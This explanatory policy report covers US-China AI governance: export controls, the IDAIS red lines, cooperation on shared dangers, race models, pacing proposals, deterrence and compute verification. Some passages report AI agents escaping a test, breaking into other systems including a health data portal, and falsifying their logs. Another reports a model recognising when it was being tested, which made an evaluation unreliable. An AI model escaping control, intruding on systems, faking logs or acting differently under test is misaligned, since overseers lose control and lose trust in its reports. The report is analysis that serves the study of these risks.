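In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on its own AI technology, after three years of condemning technology barriers. Concordia AI concluded that the draft would not end open-weight releases. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) notes that Xi had reaffirmed his support for open source in July, despite speculation that regulators might restrict it.

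The Chinese government has promised only limited openness. The Action Plan mentions the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources, which leaves each government to decide what is sensitive. Chinese officials could argue that their controls are narrower than the American ones, or that they are a response to them. In making either argument, they would concede that a state may withhold AI technology for its own security. The dispute with the United States would then be about which controls are reasonable, which the two governments could at least negotiate.

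### Censorship and the diversity of civilisations

Xi said in Shanghai that AI should not "erode or undermine the diversity of world civilizations". At home, Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, developers must therefore keep politically sensitive material out of their training data and filter their models' output.

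Costigan suggests Taiwan as a test of Beijing's repeated calls for respect for other cultures. Developers there are building a language model with government data, the languages of Taiwan's ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters, partly to reduce dependence on Chinese models. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting this work.

The contradiction is smaller if diversity means differences between states, which is how the Chinese government mostly uses the word. In the Initiative, it opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. A government can censor the chatbots its citizens use without breaking that rule. But the Chinese government also promises in the Initiative to protect privacy and avoid discrimination by belief or ethnicity, and these promises are much harder to reconcile with mass surveillance.

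In February 2025, Vance accused authoritarian regimes of using AI for surveillance and propaganda. Guo replied that China opposed "drawing ideological lines" and valued AI security. The reply, as reported in *China urges against drawing ‘ideological lines’ in AI development* in Pakistan's The Nation, did not address surveillance.

Censorship would complicate shared standards, because a Chinese safety assessment can cover political content as well as dangerous abilities. A common test would have to leave out the political content. The two governments could still warn each other about an escaped agent.

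### Factual claims behind the Chinese position

Beijing's complaint about American chip controls is stronger if Washington wants to hold back the whole Chinese industry than if it mainly wants to keep chips out of weapons. Jake Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" supports the Chinese interpretation, that the controls are aimed at the whole industry.

Making rules through the UN works only if 193 governments can agree on useful rules while those rules still matter. Models improve within months, and consensus usually takes years. If the UN is too slow, insisting on it would delay any rules at all and help Chinese developers catch up.

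China's approach also depends on developing countries wanting what it offers. Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology-governance organisations had little success, and she wants to see a broader range of countries join WAICO before concluding that it is gaining influence.

The hardest claim to check is that China would keep sharing its technology if it took the lead. Chinese companies have had strong commercial reasons to publish their models while they were behind. The government drafted its export controls when the best Chinese models were about half a year behind the frontier, and it would have more to protect if those models moved ahead.

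## The view that rivals can cooperate on a short list of shared dangers

Some researchers think the United States and China can govern part of AI together while they compete over the rest. The two governments could do this without trusting each other or agreeing on who leads, as long as both fear a few of the same outcomes and neither can prevent them alone. These researchers usually list four such dangers: biological attacks or cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists who use AI, loss of control over AI systems, accidents that one country mistakes for an attack, and machines that decide to use nuclear weapons.

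Robert Trager, who compared AI with nuclear non-proliferation in 2023, also told Henshall that summits could complement the G7 and direct US-China talks. Jeffrey Ding has since studied how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals. Kyle Chan and Melanie Sisson of Brookings have modest hopes. Before the Shenzhen summit, Chan said an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the easiest start was for each country to explain which risks it sees and what it can do at home to reduce them.

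### How far the two governments fear the same things

The common interest is clearest in biology. If a terrorist used AI to start an epidemic, it would spread to both countries, and neither could stop it alone. Companies sell DNA made to order, so if an American company refuses an order, the customer could try a Chinese one. Checking orders for dangerous sequences works well only if both countries require it.

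Hacking is more complicated because both governments want to keep criminals out of their hospitals and power grids, but also break into foreign networks themselves. If one tells the other about a flaw in widely used software, it gives up a way into those networks, so they can share warnings about a criminal group more easily than lists of unrepaired flaws.

Both governments would suffer if an AI system escaped human control, but they do not worry about this equally. Chinese officials seem to rank it below other risks, and in 2025 Michael Kratsios dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation. A warning agreement can work despite that disagreement, because an agent that breaks into foreign computers is a problem whether or not one believes AI could cause human extinction.

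Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking if an accident looked like an attack. Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident that involves nuclear command systems.

Human control of nuclear weapons is the easiest item to agree on, and Biden and Xi affirmed it in 2024. A leader who let software decide on a launch would be giving up power, so the promise requires almost no sacrifice. The agreement is therefore poor evidence that the two countries can agree on anything harder.

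### What the International Dialogues on AI Safety have asked for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists try to agree on the dangers of AI and what to do about them. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened the first with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of Baidu. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the first four statements from the meetings.

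- **Ditchley Park, October 2023.** The scientists called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. Russell said that developers who could not show their systems were safe "cannot build or deploy" them, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.
- **Beijing, March 2024.** They proposed red lines. Nobody should develop systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, carry out cyberattacks or help people build weapons of mass destruction.
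- **Venice, September 2024.** They called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for an international body to prepare for emergencies. Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines. Countries could later enforce common standards by shutting out products that broke them, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.
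- **Shanghai, July 2025.** In the Shanghai Consensus, they said some systems had already shown that they could undermine their creators' control and tended to do so. They also wanted developers to design systems to be safe from the start.
- **London, April 2026.** They warned that within a year people with very few resources would have some of the hacking abilities of a state. They asked all states to help prevent such attacks and gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination.

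The London statement is the most practical of the five. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories want governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They want these levels set in "a legal compact", not just in voluntary promises. They also want developers to check the identity of people who use the most dangerous models, and to give defenders early access so they can repair flaws first. For open-weight models, the signatories recommend removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. They also call for mandatory screening of DNA orders.

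Each leading country would build its own capacity to test models for these abilities. It would keep the most sensitive results to itself but share signs of attacks in progress with the others.

Until 2025 the Dialogues dealt mainly with AI systems that might deceive people or escape. The London signatories put human attackers first, which brings them close to Scott Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. But the red lines go well beyond a short list of warnings and precautions. One of them, a ban on systems that can improve themselves, would limit work that Anthropic and OpenAI have already begun.

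The Dialogues show that scientists from the two countries can agree, which is easier than getting their governments to agree. IDAIS says that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, but this is the organisers' account, and expressing enthusiasm at a meeting does not commit officials to anything. The signatories in Shanghai included two people from a research academy under China's industry ministry. No serving American official appears on the lists for the first four meetings.

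### The hotline, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and locks for nuclear weapons

Supporters of this view often point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear dangers while each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other. Three cases are especially relevant, though each worked partly because of conditions that are missing in AI.

The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow was cheap and revealed no secrets. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American planes were flying to the ship's aid, so that Soviet commanders would not misread their purpose. Johnson could give this assurance because he commanded the planes and knew where they were going.

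A government may know less about an AI incident than the company involved. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health data portal in June 2026, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The company may not know the truth either, because agents can falsify their logs, as those that broke into Hugging Face did. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would cost as little as the old one, but it would be useful only if companies noticed and reported incidents within hours.

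The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 mostly restrained countries other than the superpowers. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. The superpowers both wanted fewer nuclear states, and they could act on this because a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can measure. The treaty has had serious failures. Iraq and Iran ran secret programmes, and North Korea left. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

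The United States and China have a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI from third parties, but AI has no equivalent of uranium to control. Chips come closest, but a finished model is a file, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training did. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A non-proliferation deal would also depend on persuading Chinese companies, which give such files away, to hold back their most dangerous models.

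The Chinese government would also have to accept two classes of country. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, cites the criticism that a "club" of technologically advanced states can deepen inequality between countries. China once made this complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it denounced as a scheme of the superpowers and did not join until 1992. It would be a founding member of an AI club, but it has told developing countries that everyone has an equal right to the technology.

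The last case is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Sharing them served American interests because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

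RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that American and Soviet experts already knew one another. The United States had no such history with China or Pakistan, which made it harder to share the locks with them. Ding's study of these cases found that more complex safety technology requires closer technical cooperation and more trust, because each side risks exposing secrets.

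AI safety methods are rarely as separate from the rest of the system as a lock is from a bomb. Training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. The methods often belong to private companies, so a government can't simply hand them over. Software is also easy to copy, so a method that reaches one Chinese laboratory may soon spread to the others.

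The experts at least have a growing history of contact. Besides the Dialogues and the Brookings talks with Tsinghua, the American nuclear security organisation NTI has held unofficial meetings with Chinese partners since 2018. These meetings continued when official channels were not working.

### How safety work can help a rival

The main objection to the short list is that even work on safety can make a rival stronger. Tests of hacking ability can double as training material, and RAND gives two other examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly, can make a model refuse to help a terrorist, but it can also make a model repeat the Communist Party's ideology. Research into how models work inside has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially valuable to Chinese developers who are short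 of chips.

RAND also warns that an army with more reliable AI may use it for more dangerous jobs, just as a driver with good brakes may drive faster. It calls this "seatbelts and brakes". American officials likewise feared that the nuclear locks would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch, because its government would have better control over them.

RAND partly accepts the objection that China's skilled researchers will discover most of these methods anyway, but thinks that even a few months' delay could matter if AI progress speeds up. It recommends talking about less technical subjects, such as how to manage risks, where to draw red lines and how to report incidents. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

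Bucknall and colleagues examine the objection more systematically. They ask four questions about any proposed cooperation:

- Would it advance the most capable AI systems in the world?
- Would it help the rival catch up or pull ahead?
- Would it expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a power grid?
- Would it give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

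They then rate four areas of research. "Verification" means ways to confirm claims about AI, such as how much compute a developer used. "Protocols" are written procedures and standards, including definitions of an incident. "Infrastructure" covers shared software and computers for safety research. "Evaluations" are tests of what a model can do.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
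|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on protocols and verification than on evaluations and infrastructure. They don't rank the four areas further, although protocols have the lowest risk in every column. They also don't advise against cooperating on evaluations and infrastructure. A test for biased answers, for instance, reveals little that a government would want to hide.

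The ratings are judgements by people who mostly favour cooperation. Trager and Bengio are among the authors, and two others work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the Dialogues. The study also leaves out the benefits of cooperation, which may be small for protocols because they are safe to share largely when they record what everybody already knows. A common definition of an incident is an exception, because it gives away nothing and the two governments can't warn each other reliably without it.

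Scientists in the two countries already work together on AI safety. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers in the field since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, though most American work has no foreign co-author. Official cooperation would reveal little more, because so much research on the subject is already published.

More than 100 experts from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), including Yao, Bengio, Bucknall and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. They describe some safety research as an "area of mutual interest" and compare it with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing for customers. Their examples include certain evaluations and the levels of risk at which a developer should act. They cite the study by Bucknall and colleagues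 in support, although it rated evaluations as one of the harder areas.

The aviation comparison works best for accidents. Boeing loses business if an Airbus crash makes people afraid to fly, and it has no reason to fear a safer Airbus. But the American government has some reason to fear a more reliable Chinese military system.

Another difficulty is that one country may have more to share than the other. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Chinese companies acknowledged the value of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted it systematically. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory was an exception, with methods increasingly like American and British ones. Exchanging tests would therefore probably help China more at first. But Americans would also benefit if Chinese developers tested their open-weight models properly before release,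 because attackers anywhere can download those models.

### Sharing a method and sharing a result

Suppose a Chinese developer announces that its new model cannot help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and American officials want to verify this. They could ask for the complete test results, or the two countries could develop a way to check the claim without sharing those results.

To make this check possible, the developer might compute a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. A secure computer that both sides have inspected would then run an agreed test on the model with that fingerprint and produce a signed statement of whether the model stayed below an agreed level. The Americans could confirm that the developer tested the model it released and reported the outcome honestly, without seeing the weights or the model's answers.

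Bucknall and colleagues call this procedure a verifiable audit. It confirms a claim the developer has already made, so it can be done without either side learning how to build a better model. The remaining risks come from the equipment. Inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, or one side might hide a backdoor that lets it fake a pass. Publishing the software and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce the risk of a backdoor.

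The complete test results would reveal much more. Testers try to find the most a model can do, and their records show which instructions and tools brought out its best performance. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the techniques testers use can also improve the model. Researchers found that asking a language model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. A rival could also learn from biology tests which skills its own model lacks, and from hacking tests about flaws in software that hospitals still use.

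American and Soviet scientists faced a similar choice in 1988, when each country let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site in the Joint Verification Experiment. The scientists were comparing ways to check a limit on the size of tests, and neither side had to explain how its bombs worked. The experiment helped the two governments complete arms control agreements.

Bucknall and colleagues judge that methods for verifying compute are still at an early stage and that formal proofs about the behaviour of language models are even further off. A verified pass might also be misleading, because a secure computer can prove that a test took place but not that the test was any good. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a test in which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often recognised that it was being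 tested. Apollo concluded that its results could not be reliable evidence of how the model would really behave.

Even a single word can reveal something, because if a developer admits that its model has crossed the agreed level, its rivals learn that the ability is achievable. They would still learn far more from the full results, and the admission may be what the other government most needs to know.

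### Does a short list provide cover for the race?

Another objection is that talks about shared dangers let both governments look responsible while they continue to race. Bill Drexel suspected in 2023 that China might use safety talks to buy time for its developers. An American president could point to a hotline with China instead of agreeing to the limits on frontier models that voters ask for.

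The Cold War supports part of this objection. The Soviet Union had about 9,000 nuclear warheads when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and about 40,000 by 1986. The treaty's promise to negotiate on disarmament did not prevent this increase. But less than seven weeks after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline in 1963, they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They had been negotiating the test ban for years, so the hotline didn't cause it, but the hotline evidently didn't reduce the pressure to reach it either.

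The objection would be strongest if a broader agreement were available and the short list were taking its place. Chan thinks no such agreement is in sight. If he is right, refusing to cooperate on accidents would leave the race unchanged and make the accidents more dangerous. The scientists of the Dialogues have asked for red lines and a legal compact as well as warnings, so they, at least, are not treating the short list as a substitute for a broader agreement.

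Political cover is still a risk, and the best protection is to ask for commitments that require difficult changes at home. A government can announce a dialogue without making any such changes, but a working warning system requires it to make powerful companies report their failures, and screening DNA orders requires it to regulate the firms that sell the DNA.

### What has to be true

The case for the short list rests on several claims that evidence could overturn.

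- **The fear is strong enough to outlast a quarrel.** The superpowers kept their hotline through decades of hostility. China, by contrast, has suspended talks on climate, drugs and nuclear arms over Taiwan.
- **Governments will learn about incidents in time.** The Australian case counts against this. Compulsory reporting by companies could change it.
- **Criminals and terrorists are a danger that both governments want to stop.** This is very likely true of biological attacks. It would be less true of hacking if either government tolerated or hired the criminals.
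- **Safety knowledge can be separated from capability.** This looks right for incident definitions and risk levels, and doubtful for the tests that measure the most dangerous abilities.
- **Someone can still keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands.** If Chinese developers publish models about half a year behind the frontier, restrictions on American models buy defenders about half a year to prepare. A longer delay would require Chinese developers to hold some models back.

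## The view that only agreed limits on development would be enough

Some researchers and campaigners think that talks and warnings leave the main danger in place. An incident channel, for example, lets governments warn each other after an AI agent escapes, but it does not slow the race that produced the agent. Each government hurries because it expects the other to hurry, developers skip precautions to save time, and a disaster that neither country wants becomes more likely. Supporters of this view want the two governments to agree to limit development itself, which is the last of the four degrees of joint governance.

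Supporters of agreed limits disagree about how strict the limits should be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to stop all work towards superintelligence, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants only to slow frontier AI development.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the worry about hurrying. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

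A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, even its own. A laboratory could be in this position because it can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is.

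Suppose both teams start with a safety level of 0.8, and one of them considers cutting it by 0.01. Its chance of winning would rise by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, so the gain is 0.008. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by 0.01, which costs it 0.005. The cut pays, and the other team can do the same sum. They keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at a safety level of 0.5. For *n* teams the general result is

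s = µ/(en) if µ < en, and otherwise s = 1

The chance of disaster in this example is therefore one half. Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both took full precautions, but its average payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Neither team would benefit from returning to full safety alone, because it would win only one race in eight if its rival stayed at a safety level of 0.5. Both would be better off with an agreement that kept them at full safety.

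The paper's formulas give these results for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Nobody's capability | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Nobody's capability | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Nobody's capability | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Everyone's capability | 42% |

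The race is safer when ability matters more relative to haste (a higher µ). It is more dangerous when competitors know each other's capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. If that is right, the published estimates that put China about half a year behind may be making both countries less careful. Inspectors would provide information about precautions rather than capabilities, although Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build trust.

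The model shows how a race can hurt everyone in it, but it doesn't prove that only limits can help. In the first example, halving the enmity removes the danger completely, and the paper recommends shared projects and mergers between teams as well as agreements. The United States also has competing companies of its own, and a deal that left them free to race one another would leave much of the pressure in place.

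### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Whether an agreement could hold depends on what a country would gain by racing while the other paused. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. In a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, each country does better by pausing with the other than by racing alone, so each wants to pause as long as the other does.

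Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. The first two rows of the table use their illustrative payoffs. The last two rows change one number, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

| One country's payoff | If the other pauses | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: pause | 10 | 0 |
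| Stag hunt: race | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: pause | 10 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 12 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other country is pausing. In the stag hunt, pausing is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so pausing is better once *p* is above one in nine. An agreement then only has to provide some reassurance, and the checks on it can be far from perfect. If the reward for racing alone rose from 2 to 9, each country would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other was pausing. If it rose to 12, no amount of reassurance would be enough, and the agreement would have to make cheating unprofitable, for example by catching it early enough for the other country to respond.

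Katzke and Futerman think there is little to gain from racing alone because the assumption that makes people want to race also makes racing dangerous. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, a nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it was finished. Capabilities would probably have to grow very fast to produce such an advantage, which would leave little time to learn how to control them. The few people in charge of the system could also use it against their own country's democracy.

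Governments may not see it that way. In one of the paper's examples, American leaders are 90 per cent confident that they could control a superintelligence. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which they consider as bad as losing control of their own. They build one because they prefer a 10 per cent risk to a 20 per cent risk. To change their minds, an agreement would have to convince them that the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was below 10 per cent.

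In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show how the same two countries can move from one game to another. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. Their main variable, *C*, is the harm from losing control relative to the value of winning safely. Suppose two equally capable countries believe that the winner takes everything and are fairly sure what winning requires. By the paper's formulas, both race if *C* is below about 1.6. Above that, each prefers to pause if the other does. Above about 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

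The result changes when one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both countries behaved alike. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, because the leader's pause raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The paper calls this outcome "Subversion".

Nobody can measure *C*, and the outcome depends on how large political leaders think it is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Roussel et al., 2026) cites a warning that fear of falling behind could push officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, much as some people in the Cold War said "better dead than Red". Two of Roussel's six co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND reach a compatible result in *A Prisoner's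 Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Countries are more likely to speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable.

### Proposals for pacing and for a treaty

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of American AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked their government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the means to slow down if this ever became necessary, as Nolan explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). This asks for less than an immediate slowdown, and it leaves the American government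 to work out how to bring in China.

OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into other companies' systems. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an Institute for Progress paper by Fist, Khan and colleagues, answered the letter with a cautious plan. Governments would first define the point at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. If companies passed it, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading existing AI. The plan includes diplomacy with China, but also measures to extend the American lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. Fist, Khan and colleagues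 are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because the OpenAI agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

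*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that Amodei set out four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, which he compared with the missile limits of the 1970s. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to keep or strengthen restrictions on chips, chipmaking equipment, the theft of models and unauthorised distillation.

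*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, called for American legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits. Amodei still wanted safety coordination with China alongside export controls, but he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". This is hard to reconcile with his own scheme, whose highest level is a full pause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country.

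Aditya Sinha, who wrote the New Indian Express column, calls the first essay a "Subversion document" because it assumes that China will keep racing and relies on export controls to hold it back. Sinha argues that in the model a follower stops when its fear of catastrophe grows, and that cutting its chip supply does not increase that fear. This is consistent with the model's formulas, in which the follower's threshold for pausing rises as it falls further behind. But the model also assumes that racing against a paused leader multiplies a follower's odds by about 4.5, however far behind it is, which seems doubtful for a country that lacks the chips to race.

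Falcucci objects, in a reader's letter to The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*), that it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger". Amodei could reply that governments have often signed arms agreements with countries they described in worse terms.

Under MIRI's draft international agreement, which Aaron Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition and accept the same restrictions. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. Members would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or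 make compliance harder to verify.

People could keep using existing AI systems that members considered safe. Scher and colleagues thought the plan was technically sufficient at the time but acknowledged that the political will was missing and that better training methods could weaken the plan.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, did not expect a treaty and suggested a more modest start. Before the September 2026 summit, it urged the two governments to share their concerns about loss of control and begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development.

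### Deterrence in place of an agreement

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a rival way to restrain the race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is the former head of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They think no great power would let another build an AI that could dominate it. The threatened country would first sabotage the project with cyberattacks on the training run or, if those failed, physical attacks on data centres. If each government expects such an attack, neither will try to dominate the other.

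The three authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. It needs no treaty and very little trust. The United States would treat China as a rival to deter and would have to accept that China can deter it too. The authors also want both countries to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to go on competing economically.

The analogy with nuclear weapons is weak in several ways. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a government may not be able to tell when a rival's AI project has become a bid for dominance. It might strike too early and start a war over an ordinary commercial model, or wait too long because the decisive advance was a new algorithm that satellites could not detect. Sabotage might only delay a project, especially if its owners kept copies of the model elsewhere. And a government that feared sabotage would have good reason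 to hide its work and spread it over many sites, which would make any later agreement harder to check.

Katzke and Futerman expect the same attacks but treat them as a reason to avoid the race. A government that is falling behind might wrongly believe it could keep a limited attack from turning into a nuclear war. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly entered direct military conflict. They also point out that tight security would require a country to concentrate its project in a few places, which would make the project easier to destroy in one attack.

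Katzke and Futerman suggest that once leaders understand how dangerous the race is, fear of conflict may be enough to enforce a treaty. But each government would need to know what the other had promised and whether it was complying, so the problem of verification would remain.

### How governments could check a limit

The two governments could ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's revoked executive order. To reach that threshold in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 H100 chips running at typical efficiency. Those chips and their cooling would use about 45 megawatts, enough to power more than 30,000 American homes. MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations would be much harder to police, because a developer could reach it in the same time with about 320 chips, which would fit in an ordinary office building.

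Inspectors would start by counting chips. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip there and track it to its owner. If a data centre had fewer chips than the register showed, they would know some were missing. A count wouldn't show how the chips are used, and it would miss stocks from before the agreement. In 2025 the think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably taken about 140,000 advanced chips to China the year before, although the true number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The central estimate is more than four times the number the hidden run would need.

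No international register of AI chips exists, though parts of one do. Manufacturers keep sales records, and in 2025 Nvidia built optional software that uses signal delays to estimate a chip's location. For a register to work, China would have to open its own chip factories to the people who kept it.

Governments can already monitor large data centres by satellite, which can photograph construction, power lines and cooling equipment. Since 2025, Epoch AI has used satellite images and building permits to estimate the size of the largest American sites. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be very hard to keep secret. But as Sinha puts it, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Small sites are also easy to miss, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many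 of them.

Inspectors could attach monitoring devices to find out what the chips are doing. Thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of data in a large training run, while answering users' questions usually needs fewer chips working together. A device on the network cables could therefore detect many forbidden runs without recording what the model was learning. It would be less useful against AI agents that do research on better AI, because running them looks much like ordinary use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, found that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies such devices would need.

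Checking training records would be more exact. A developer would save its model at regular intervals, log the data and instructions used in between, and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each saved version. The inspectors would choose a saved version at random, repeat the training that followed it on a computer that both countries trusted, and check whether this produced the next version. This could expose a developer that had underreported its compute or lied about how it trained a model. It would not detect undeclared training runs, and small differences between chips can make even an honest run hard to repeat exactly. Such methods are still at an early stage, as Bucknall and colleagues found.

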